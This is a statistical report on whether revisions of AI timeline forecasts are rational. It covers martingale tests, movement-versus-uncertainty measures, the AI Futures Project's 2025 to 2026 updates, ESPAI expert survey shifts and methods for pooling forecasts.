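Most published timelines are median dates, and the martingale property doesn't apply to medians. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the milestone arrives in 2030 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2100. Her median is 2030. If she is about to learn which date is correct, her median has a 60% chance of staying at 2030 and a 40% chance of moving to 2100. Her expected median is therefore 0.6 × 2030 + 0.4 × 2100 = 2058, which is 28 years later than her current median, even though she is updating correctly.

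If the two probabilities are swapped, her median starts at 2100 and the expected value of her revised median is 2072, so she expects it to move 28 years earlier rather than later. A coherent forecaster can therefore expect her median to move earlier.

A test of her revisions should follow her probability of arrival by a fixed year, because that probability is a martingale, meaning its expected future value equals its current value. In the original example, she now gives arrival by 2050 a 60% chance. That probability will eventually become 100% or 0%, and its expected value is 60%.

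The mean date is also a martingale, as long as she gives no probability to "never". In the original example, it is 2058 beforehand, and its expected value afterwards is also 2058. But *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that a series of means alone can never look too volatile, because any such series could be common for a rational forecaster whose possible outcomes are spread widely enough. A mean that swings between 2040 and 2060 would be odd if she were sure of arrival this century, but not if she gave some probability to the year 5000. We also need to know her variance to judge the swings.

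### Yudkowsky and Lewis on steady drift

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has complained that Metaculus forecasts of AI dates moved in a predictable direction. In his view, a better Bayesian keeps seeing others update "in excruciatingly predictable directions" years after she did, while her own beliefs follow a random walk. He wondered whether the site would give saner answers if it asked what its own forecast would be in three years.

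Gregory Lewis, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that a rational forecaster's beliefs often move in one direction for a long time. The martingale property fixes only the average of her future forecasts, so a likely small change in one direction can balance an unlikely large change in the other. On a question with a deadline, for example, the forecast falls a little each day the event doesn't happen.

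Lewis's other example has no such deadline effect. Suppose a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning a few months before the French election of 2022. She thinks he will probably win, so she expects that the next news will probably favour him. If it does, she moves to 63%, and if it doesn't, she falls to 54%. With a two-thirds chance of good news, her expected forecast after the news is still 60%. If Macron is going to win, her record will probably show many small rises and a few larger falls.

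Yudkowsky is right that a forecaster who expects her probability to be higher next year, on average, should raise it now. He is wrong if he means that rises and falls should be equally likely, because a martingale requires only that the expected change be zero. One reader of Lewis's post thought Yudkowsky had made a narrower claim, that the advances in machine learning that moved Metaculus were foreseeable. That may be true, but we can't establish it from the shape of the series. We would need evidence that somebody had forecast those advances and had also been right about what would not happen.

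Lewis explains how a forecaster can anticipate the crowd's movements and still score worse than the crowd. Suppose the crowd gives 90% to each of ten events, nine of which happen, and one person gives 99% to all ten. The crowd later moves towards her on the nine events that happen. Yet her average Brier score is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090, because her larger error on the one event that didn't happen outweighs her smaller errors on the other nine.

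Slow updating is common and also produces long runs in one direction, so skewed expectations do not rule it out. Another reader guessed that the pattern on Metaculus was about twice as likely if its users updated too slowly, though he admitted he had made the number up. That ratio would raise a 50% probability of slow updating to about 67%. Lewis would rather check calibration across many questions. If people update too slowly, their later forecasts on each question should be more underconfident than their early ones.

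### How likely should you think it is that you will change your mind?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has used the martingale property to show that there are limits on how much a person can expect to change her mind. He was writing about people who gave a low probability to an AI catastrophe and became worried after trying a new system such as GPT-4. A coherent forecaster who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% must think she has at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%.

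To derive this, let q be the chance that her forecast ever reaches 10%, and suppose she freezes it the first time it does. Freezing it makes no difference to the average, because from that moment on the expected change is zero. In a share q of her possible futures the forecast ends at 10% or more, and in the others it can't be below zero. The average has to be 1%, so

1% ≥ q × 10%

and q is at most 10%. In general, someone at probability a can give at most a/b to ever reaching a higher probability b.

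The limit applies to what a forecaster expects before the news. If she says 1% today but thinks she will probably be at 10% once she sees the next generation of systems, she has contradicted herself. Carlsmith thinks many people were in roughly this position, because they expected AI to improve a great deal but the risk felt abstract until they could talk to the improved system.

A person who went from 1% to 10% didn't necessarily make a mistake. Up to one in ten coherent people who start at 1% could do so, and those who did are the ones who write about it. Counting how many people made this change is a weaker test than it seems, because they all saw the same systems. If 100 coherent people start at 1%, on average no more than ten should reach 10%. But if the same news persuades either all of them or none, there could be a 10% chance that all 100 reach it. Carlsmith also warns against using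 the bound as a reason not to change a forecast. Someone whose evidence now supports 10% should say 10% and admit that the old number was wrong.

The same inequality also applies to median dates. A forecaster's median moves to year t or earlier only if her probability of arrival by t reaches 50%, and the chance of that is at most twice her current probability of arrival by t. The invented curve at the start of this report has a median of 2045 and gives a 5% probability of arrival by 2030 and 20% by 2035. A forecaster with this curve should therefore see at most a 10% chance that her median will ever be 2030 or earlier, and at most a 40% chance that it will ever be 2035 or earlier.

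### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin built a test that uses a whole series of probabilities. They start from the idea that a person who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. If π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on are her successive probabilities for one event, then

movement = (π₁ − π₀)² + (π₂ − π₁)² + …

uncertainty at time t = πₜ(1 − πₜ)

Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The reduction in uncertainty is the starting value minus the final value, and it is negative if the forecaster ends up less certain.

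For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Over a single step, some algebra shows that

movement − reduction = (2πₜ − 1) × (πₜ − πₜ₊₁)

She knows the first factor before the news arrives, and the second has an expected value of zero by the martingale property, so their product also has an expected value of zero. So does the sum of these products over any number of steps. If the question of whether the event happens is eventually settled, her uncertainty ends at zero, and her expected total movement is π₀(1 − π₀).

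A forecaster who starts at 10% should therefore expect a total movement of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The table shows four ways she might reach 100%.

| Path from 10% to 100% | Movement | Expected at the start |
|---|---|---|
| One jump | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Nine steps of 10 points | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Ninety steps of 1 point | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 10%, 50%, 10%, 50%, 100% | 0.73 | 0.09 |

A rational forecaster can make the single jump, even though its movement is nine times the expected amount. If one announcement will settle the question, her forecast has a 10% chance of jumping to 100%, a movement of 0.81, and a 90% chance of falling to 0%, a movement of 0.01. Weighted by their probabilities, these movements average 0.09. The test applies to averages over many questions, so a forecaster fails it if the average movement of her 10% forecasts is well above or below 0.09.

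Too much movement in a forecaster's estimates suggests that she overreacts to news, or that she forgets what she knew before and relies on the latest news. Too little suggests that she underreacts, or that she reads new evidence as support for what she already believes. To tell the two causes apart in each case, we need to know what a Bayesian would have concluded from the same news. Overreaction and strong confirmation bias leave people too certain, while underreaction and forgetting older evidence leave them not certain enough.

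Careless answers also add movement. If a forecaster's real view stays at 20% but she alternates between reporting 15% and 25%, each change adds 0.01. After 16 changes, her movement totals 0.16, which is all the movement a person starting at 20% should expect.

### What real forecasters do

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty. Forecasters whose predictions moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests a stable habit.

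They also examined an algorithm that estimates each team's chance of winning during a baseball game, and found that its estimates moved slightly too little. In sports markets on the betting exchange Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal after the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

The excess among the human forecasters counts against the view that people mostly update too slowly. However, those forecasters were following elections, treaties and conflicts that would be settled fairly soon. Someone who overreacts to news about next month's election might still ignore news that bears on AI in 2050.

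A Metaculus user ran a different test to examine the complaint that the site's forecasts are slow to update. He checked whether a change in the community forecast on one day predicted the change on the next, using about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If the community updated too slowly, a rise would tend to follow a rise.

In general he found the opposite. After a rise of one point, the forecast tended to fall the next day, probably because a few new entries can randomly move the forecast on a question with few forecasters. On questions with many forecasters, the forecast tended slightly to keep moving in the same direction, with a correlation he judged by eye to be perhaps 0.1. He also tried gaps of several days, and concluded that he had needed to torture the data to find any momentum.

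Slight momentum in the community forecast wouldn't show that individuals update badly, because Metaculus keeps an old entry until its owner changes it. If news on Monday warrants a higher forecast and a quarter of the forecasters revise their entries each day, the community forecast will rise for several days even if each person makes the right change when she logs in.

The test also has to include the final jump when a question is settled. If the question closes as soon as the event happens and the data leave out the jump to 100%, only the drops remain, as in the runs of the ten-sided die without a zero. Even a perfect forecaster's revisions would then look predictable.

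One reader asked whether the analysis had used log-odds, the form in which Bayes' rule adds evidence. Expecting changes in log-odds to average zero would have been an error, because log-odds aren't a martingale even when the probabilities are. Suppose a forecaster at 80% has a two-thirds chance of going to 90% and a one-third chance of going to 60%. Her expected probability is still 80%, but her log-odds start at 1.39 and have an expected value of 1.60 after the news. A Bayesian's log-odds drift upwards above 50% and downwards below it, so a test on log-odds would detect momentum even in a perfect forecaster.

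In another analysis of Metaculus, forecasts were less accurate on questions where the community forecast had moved more during the second half of the time the question was open. One explanation is that hard questions produce more surprises, which cause both the movement and the errors. This is more likely than the possibility some readers raised, that updating makes forecasts worse.

Nobody appears to have published either kind of test for AI questions alone. The analysis of 1,000 questions covered only yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't address the date questions that Yudkowsky complained about.

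### Why one open question tells us so little

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2040, and in the next four yearly surveys she says 15%, 12%, 20% and 25%. Her total movement is 0.0123. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their averaged test only on data with a total movement of at least 3, because below that it can wrongly classify a rational forecaster as irrational. We would need about 240 series like hers. They would also have to concern largely unrelated events, but forecasts of HLMI, FAOL and AGI all respond to the same news.

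A test can reject a single series if it moves enough. A person who starts at 10% has an expected total movement of 0.09, so the chance that her movement ever exceeds 1.8 is at most 5%. Each swing between 10% and 25% adds only 0.0225, so she would need 80 of them to reach 1.8. Denain and Steinhardt give a similar limit for larger swings. A coherent forecaster has less than one chance in a million of crossing between 20% and 80% ten times. AI timelines rarely swing that much, and these limits can't detect someone who moves too little, because any single series could come from a Bayesian, however little it moves.

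Before a question resolves, the movement test can make underreaction look like overreaction. Our forecaster's uncertainty rose from 0.09 to 0.1875, so her movement exceeds her reduction in uncertainty by 0.11, which would suggest she overreacted. However, the formula counts every rise from below 50% as excess movement, even when a forecaster should have gone to 60% and rose gradually to only 25%. This bias averages out only once the milestone arrives or the deadline passes.

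Counting how many revisions go in the same direction is no better as a test. If rises and falls were equally likely, five yearly changes would all go the same way about 6% of the time. If skewed expectations made each change 80% likely to go in one particular direction, this would happen about 33% of the time.

### The AI Futures Project, 2025 to 2026

Some forecasters publish their reasons as well as their numbers, which lets us examine each revision directly. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has revised its timelines repeatedly since. Its main forecasters are Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records their median dates for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all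 cognitive tasks. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

Several newspapers reported a longer delay than that for Kokotajlo. They compared 2027, which had been the single most likely year, with a new median, and some also mistook the website's default settings, which were Lifland's, for Kokotajlo's. A forecaster's most likely year can be well before the median in the same forecast, so part of the reported delay was not a revision.

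From April 2026 the dates moved earlier again. The posts give reasons for each step, and these are of two kinds.

| Update | Forecast | New observations | Changes of model or question |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder 3 to 5 years later in the model | AI systems' time horizons grew more slowly than expected | Diminishing returns, a bug, limits on computing power for experiments |
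| April 2026 | Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) | Test results for new AI systems, fast growth in coding agents | New version of METR's test suite, lower threshold for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2030 (Lifland) | Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, company revenue | Two new forecasting methods, a clearer assumption about slowdowns |
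| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 (all authors) | METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic | Several simple extrapolations, a search for faults in the old model |

An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. A superhuman coder is somewhat stronger, and a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) could also replace the human researchers.

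The December revision mostly corrected flaws in the old model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks down a five-year shift in the date for a superhuman coder. About two years came from giving AI a smaller role in speeding up its own development before that point. The old model's makers had unknowingly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder as it goes on, and the model also contained a bug. Another year came from including the computing power that experiments need, and one more from slower projected growth in computing power and staff. Of the remaining year, 0.6 came from test results that had fallen short of the old model's projections.

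Only that last part is clearly conditionalisation. When the group found the bug, it learned that the old date did not follow from its own assumptions, but it learned nothing new about AI. Applying Bayes' rule requires a forecaster to know already what her assumptions imply, so there is no likelihood ratio for a bug. The revision can still be an improvement, but we have to judge it by whether the new model is better.

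A forecaster can allow for such errors in advance. Lifland did this in April 2025, when the model's output for a superhuman coder was December 2028 but he forecast 2030, partly because he suspected the model had faults. His adjustment was in the right direction but too small, and he later moved his AGI median by four years.

Kokotajlo wrote in the December post that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected his next update, planned for a few months later, to be in that direction. If he meant that his probability for a fixed year would rise on average, he should have raised it immediately. But he may have meant his median, which can drift, or only the most likely direction, which is Lewis's point. His next update did move earlier. In December he had also listed some results that would shorten his timelines, including continued fast growth in time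 horizons and revenue, and both then occurred. He didn't say how far they should move him, so we can check the direction of his update but not its size.

The April update mixes the two kinds of reason more closely. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that new systems had kept up the fast growth in time horizons seen since 2024, which is an observation. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double steadily every four months, as he estimated, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The change would be conditionalisation if he had already spread his belief over several thresholds and had thought such an impressive system more likely under the low ones. Otherwise, he was choosing a new assumption after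 seeing the result.

The event being forecast changed in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. They acknowledge that they had not been clear about this before, and that some of them had assumed it while the group's documents implied otherwise. The new assumption can change a forecast substantially even if the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. Suppose an author sees a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by 2029 if nobody slows development down, and a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. His overall forecast is 48%, and it becomes 60% when he adopts the new assumption.

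The same post reports that three forecasting methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs to all three. The post acknowledges that its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views when choosing inputs, though they mostly avoided looking at the results as they chose.

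November's update contains the clearest example of conditionalisation. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive. The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, just as we counted only the futures that included a pass in the first example. In the futures that remained, the median date for SAR was February 2027.

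Filtering on 1.7 alone ignores uncertainty about the overall acceleration, which METR would not have been surprised to find anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Jeffrey's rule would instead weight the dates for several possible speed-ups by how likely each now seems. The group also filtered on an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026, which moved the date later because it implied a slower build-up than in most of the futures that matched 1.7.

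A result to which the model gave a probability of less than 4% is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster had put 90% on the old model and 10% on a rival that gave the result a 30% chance. The joint probability of the old model and the result was at most 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036, and that of the rival and the result was 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03. She should now give the rival, and its date for SAR, at least 45% of the weight in her forecast. That would be ordinary conditionalisation, because her prior already covered both models. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations after the surprise, and say they could not reach strong conclusions about where the model had gone wrong. Their final forecast also draws on simple extrapolations, most of which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. That forecast is a considered judgement that nobody could have calculated from the August forecast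 and METR's report.

Even so, a coherent forecaster could have made a change this large. In August, Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. A straight line between those points gives roughly 18% by the end of 2027. SAR comes after an Automated Coder in the group's model, so his probability for SAR by then can't have been higher. By the limit for medians, he should have given at most a 36% chance that his SAR median would ever move to 2027 or earlier. To move it there by Bayes' rule, he needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 4.5.

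In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thinks that many of the revisions after METR's report came too late. He argues that people should already have believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their internal pace, so they should have learned little from the report. His own probability of SAR in 2027 is somewhat under 50%. Whether his criticism applies to the AI Futures Project depends on what its members would have predicted just before the report. If they already thought a speed-up of 1.7 was likely by then, they should hardly have changed their forecast. If they were still near 4%, a large revision was right, but they had to explain why they had updated so little on the companies' earlier statements. The last forecast they published before the report dates from August.

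## Comparing one survey with the next

News reports usually reduce an expert survey to the year by which the group as a whole gives a milestone a 50% chance. In ESPAI, that year for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2042 between the 2016 and 2024 rounds. The change doesn't by itself show that any researcher updated, because each round drew a new sample. The date also depends on how the organisers combine thousands of answers into one curve. Even if every member of a group updates by Bayes' rule, the group's average forecast can violate it.

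### From 2061 to 2042

| Responses collected | Venues whose authors were invited | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The dates come from Portfolio.hu, except for 2060, which is the later figure from AI Impacts.

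The last two shifts span several years but require only small changes in odds. The 2022 group gave a 50% chance by 2060. The 2023 curve reaches 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, so a straight line between those points gives about 56% for 2060. The curve's actual value is probably a little higher because it bends. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 to 1.5 would be enough for a single person to make that change, and about the same ratio would move her median from 2047 to 2042 a year later. A fairly small difference between two samples could therefore produce a shift of several years.

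The biggest shift, between 2022 and 2023, came when the organisers went from recruiting at two venues to six. Suppose the researchers belong to two camps that never change their minds. One gives HLMI a 60% chance by 2050 and the other gives 40%. If the first camp grows from 30% to 50% of the sample, the average for 2050 rises from 46% to 50%. If the average probability climbs half a percentage point a year, the date at which it reaches 50% moves from about 2058 to 2050. AI Impacts reports that the wider pool gave similar answers on existential risk. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who agree about risk can still disagree about dates. A better check would compare the 50% date from the 2022 survey with one calculated from only the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original venues.

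The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. In 2023, researchers who studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns of a bias in the other direction, since surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Such biases are a bigger problem for comparing surveys when they grow or shrink, because a constant bias distorts every date but may largely cancel out of the change between them. The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. According to Portfolio.hu, the organisers think the 2024 sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the six venues. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, having too few of them in the sample would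 have made the 2024 date too late.

The organisers also changed how they found email addresses and experimented with payments. The questions changed least, with small edits to task descriptions and some additions.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which gave researchers a reason to change their minds. The FAOL date, which was 2164 in the 2022 round, also moved earlier both times, though a change in the sample could have moved both dates. The shift from 2023 to 2024 is easier to interpret than the previous one because both rounds used the same six venues. Researchers probably did come to expect earlier dates over this period, but the headline dates are a poor measure of how much their views changed.

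### Fitting a curve to three answers

Since ESPAI's fixed-years questions ask about different calendar years in each round, the organisers need a full curve for each person before they can compare rounds. They use the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ xᵏ⁻¹ e⁻ˣ dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

Here t is the number of years from the survey, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis. The hazard rate is constant if the shape k is 1, rises over time if k is larger, and falls if k is smaller.

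Each participant gives three points, but the curve has only two adjustable numbers, k and θ. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 200. Her 50% date is twice as far away as her 10% date, so k must be about 4.5. For the 50% date to fall at 20 years, θ must then be about 4.8. The resulting curve reaches 90% after 35 years instead of 200.

Software has to choose which of her answers to miss, and the organisers' squared error leads to a different choice from the log loss that Adamczewski recommends. For each point, the log loss is

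−[p × ln F + (1 − p) × ln(1 − F)]

where p is her probability and F is the curve's. The table compares two gamma curves for this respondent. The last column shows how much the total log loss exceeds that of a perfect match.

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 200 years | Squared error | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | | |
| Curve with k = 4.5 | 10% | 50% | almost 100% | 0.01 | 2.8 |
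| Curve with k = 0.5 | 31% | 43% | 93% | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Squared error is lower for the first curve, which matches two of her answers but gives almost no probability to the very long wait she thought 10% likely. Log loss is lower for the second, which misses all three answers by a moderate amount. Adamczewski found the first pattern in the real data. The worst fits matched two points exactly and missed the third badly, and the third was always the 10% or the 90% point.

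He also replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. This changed some individual forecasts drastically but hardly moved the group's curve. He tried other standard families of curves too, with either measure of error, and none made much difference. He suspects this is because most of the gamma fits were already acceptable.

### Pooling the curves

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. ESPAI's organisers pool by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. If they instead averaged everyone's years for each probability, a few people who wrote enormous numbers would push every date millennia away. Adamczewski takes the median, which gives the same curve whether he applies it to probabilities or to years.

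This choice matters far more than the shape of the individual curves. His headline forecast differs from the published dates mainly because of this choice and because it combines the answers about HLMI and FAOL with equal weight.

| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
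| Both questions combined, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's table gives 2110 as the 50% date for FAOL, where Grace and colleagues report 2116.

We can roughly separate the two causes by combining the questions without the median. The average of the first two curves would be about 34% in 2048 and 65% in 2110, when HLMI is at 80% and FAOL at 50%. It would reach 50% around 2080 if we draw straight lines between the points, and probably somewhat earlier on the real curves. Combining the questions therefore accounts for most of the move from 2047 to 2073. The median mainly affects the two ends. It lowers the probability for 2048 from about 34% to 20% and brings the 80% date forward to 2103, earlier than on either original curve.

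The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues shows the same thing without combining questions. Its paper, *Forecasting AI Progress*, describes a third way to pool, which draws a gamma curve using the median k and median θ across respondents. This produced a steeper curve than averaging the probabilities, but nearly the same 50% date. Applied to the 2016 ESPAI answers, it moved the 50% date for HLMI from 2061 to 2058. Changing only the pooling rule thus moved the 2016 date by more than the date changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

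The median can also be unstable when a group is split. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of forecasts near zero and another near 100%. Suppose 51 people say 2% and 50 people say 95%. The median is 2%, but if one person switches from the first cluster to the second, it jumps to 95%, while the average rises by less than one percentage point. A slightly different sample could have the same effect. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it for convenience.

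AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds, and the code lets users change all of these settings. Anyone comparing 2047 with 2042, or with a date from a future round, should check that both dates were calculated with the same settings.

### Why an average of Bayesians can break Bayes' rule

The group's average could change between surveys in a way that violates Bayes' rule, even if the organisers question the same people every time, the analysis never changes, and every member follows the rule perfectly.

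Let E be some event, such as an AI system passing a hard test, and let H be a hypothesis about the future. Forecaster A thinks E is 90% likely and would put H at 80% if E happened. Forecaster B thinks E is 10% likely and would put H at 20% if E happened.

| | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of E | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Probability of both E and H | 72% | 2% | 37% |
| Probability of H after E happens | 80% | 20% | 50% |

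Suppose two forecasters, A and B, both update by Bayes' rule, and A thinks event E is 90% likely while B thinks it is 10% likely. After E happens, A's probability of advanced AI by a given date moves to 80% and B's moves to 20%, so their average is 50%. But if we treat their averaged earlier forecasts as one person's beliefs and apply Bayes' rule, we get 74%. A critic who saw only the averages would conclude that the group had badly underreacted.

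The two answers differ because they give A and B different weights. Conditioning the averaged forecast on E gives A nine times the weight of B, because A thought E nine times as likely, and 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% is 74%. Averaging the two forecasts again after E happens gives them equal weight, regardless of how likely each forecaster had thought E was. An organiser could make the two answers agree by reweighting the forecasters by the probability each had given E. ESPAI can't do this, since it doesn't collect those probabilities and has different respondents each time.

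The group average doesn't have to be a martingale either. Suppose A and B would both give H 20% if E didn't happen. Before the news, A's forecast for H is 74% and B's is 20%, so the average is 47%. Their average forecast for E is 50%, and their average for H will be 50% if E happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected new average is therefore 35%, below the current 47%. A survey average can thus fail a test that compares a person's present forecast with her expected future one, even when nobody in the group has made a mistake. The average may also look like a correct Bayesian update when half the group overreacts and half underreacts. Switching to the median doesn't help, because for two people it equals the average.

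Geometric pooling avoids the problem if everyone agrees on the likelihood ratio. It multiplies the members' odds and takes the nth root, where n is the number of members. If every member multiplies her odds by the same L, the pooled odds are also multiplied by L:

√(o₁L × o₂L) = L × √(o₁ × o₂)

For example, if two people give forecasts of 20% and 80%, their odds are 1/4 and 4, and their pooled odds are 1, or 50%. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, their odds are 3/4 and 12, and their pooled odds are 3, or 75%. Updating the pooled forecast directly gives the same result. An ordinary average of the two probabilities would have gone from 50% to about 68%.

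A and B disagree on the likelihood ratio. For A, E is mild evidence for H, with a ratio of about 1.4, while for B it is no evidence. Geometric pooling can still give the same result before and after people learn E, but only if the organiser pools their probabilities for every combination of E and H. The pooled weights for "E and H" and "E without H" are √(0.72 × 0.02) and √(0.18 × 0.08), which are both 0.12. Conditioning on E therefore gives 50%, the same as pooling A's 80% and B's 20% afterwards. In a real survey, this would require people to answer a great many questions about combinations of events.

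The drawback of geometric pooling is that a single forecast of zero overrides all the others. If 99 people give a milestone a 50% chance and one gives it 0%, the product of their odds is zero, and so is the group's forecast. If somebody else says 100%, the result is undefined. Forecasts close to zero also have a large effect. In Adamczewski's example, changing one of two forecasts from 1% to 0.1% while the other stays at 10% lowers the geometric pool from 3.2% to 1.0%, but lowers the average only from 5.5% to 5.05%. The larger drop is reasonable if the forecaster really thinks the event is ten times less likely, but not if she is guessing.

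The floors and ceilings that Adamczewski tried prevent this veto. On the HLMI and FAOL data, he found that the ordinary average roughly matched a geometric pool with limits of about 10% and 90%, which he considers extreme. Limits also bring back the original problem, because someone who goes from 0.1% to 0.3% has tripled her odds, but with a floor of 10% her contribution to the group forecast doesn't change.

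### The same people, asked again

Matched panels question the same people again, so changes in the sample can't explain a shift in the forecasts. Researchers can also examine how each person revised their forecast before pooling the results.

For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 ESPAI. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to a usable earlier forecast in the same format. These 49 people answered the 2016 question about HLMI again a little over three years later. The year by which their pooled forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that wasn't statistically significant.

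Those three years without HLMI should have moved the date to about 2065 if the hazard rate is constant, or to about 2069 if the rate is unknown. With a constant rate, the rest of the move to 2076 requires only evidence that is about 1.3 times as likely if HLMI won't arrive by then as if it will. So the panel's fourteen-year shift is consistent with sensible updating on slightly discouraging news, but also with sampling noise.

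The fresh sample of 2019 looked more stable, with a 50% date of 2060 compared with 2058 for 2016. But the survey asked this sample about an easier milestone, in which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. ESPAI's definition of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires every task. If researchers' views had stayed the same, the 2019 date should have been earlier. The slightly later date therefore fits a modest shift towards scepticism, in line with the panel.

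People in the same fresh sample expected 13 of 18 nearer milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had, including a bestselling novel written by AI, which they expected about 25 years sooner. In 2019, there was no significant correlation between a person's milestone dates and their date for human-level machine intelligence. The two forecasts may seem inconsistent because many researchers apparently didn't treat the nearer milestones as steps towards human-level machine intelligence, or hadn't thought about how the two were related.

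A panel of volunteers isn't a random sample of the original group. Among the 2016 respondents, 29% of those who ignored the second invitation had studied in Asia as undergraduates, compared with 14% of those who replied. The panel can show how its members' forecasts changed, but other researchers' forecasts may have changed differently.

LEAP has a larger panel and a shorter gap between surveys. In the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026, panellists forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician and writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panellist divided 100% probability among the levels, and the weighted average is that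 panellist's expected level.

| Group | Expected level, 2025 | Expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both surveys, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

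The shares imply that about 40 people made a large move up and 29 made a large move down, so much of the individual movement cancelled out in the averages. Some of that movement may have been random variation rather than updating. If each person's answers varied randomly around a fixed view with a standard deviation of 0.63 of a level, about 26% of people would still have moved by more than one level.

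This kind of noise can't easily explain the group shifts. With roughly 200 experts, it would move the average by only about 0.06 of a level in a typical repeat, but the experts' average moved by 0.20. The superforecasters' shift is also more than three times what we'd expect from noise, if about 60 of them answered twice. The panel as a whole probably came to expect a larger impact, unless something affected everyone's answers in the same way. For instance, the surrounding questions had changed, and the 2026 survey also asked about AGI.

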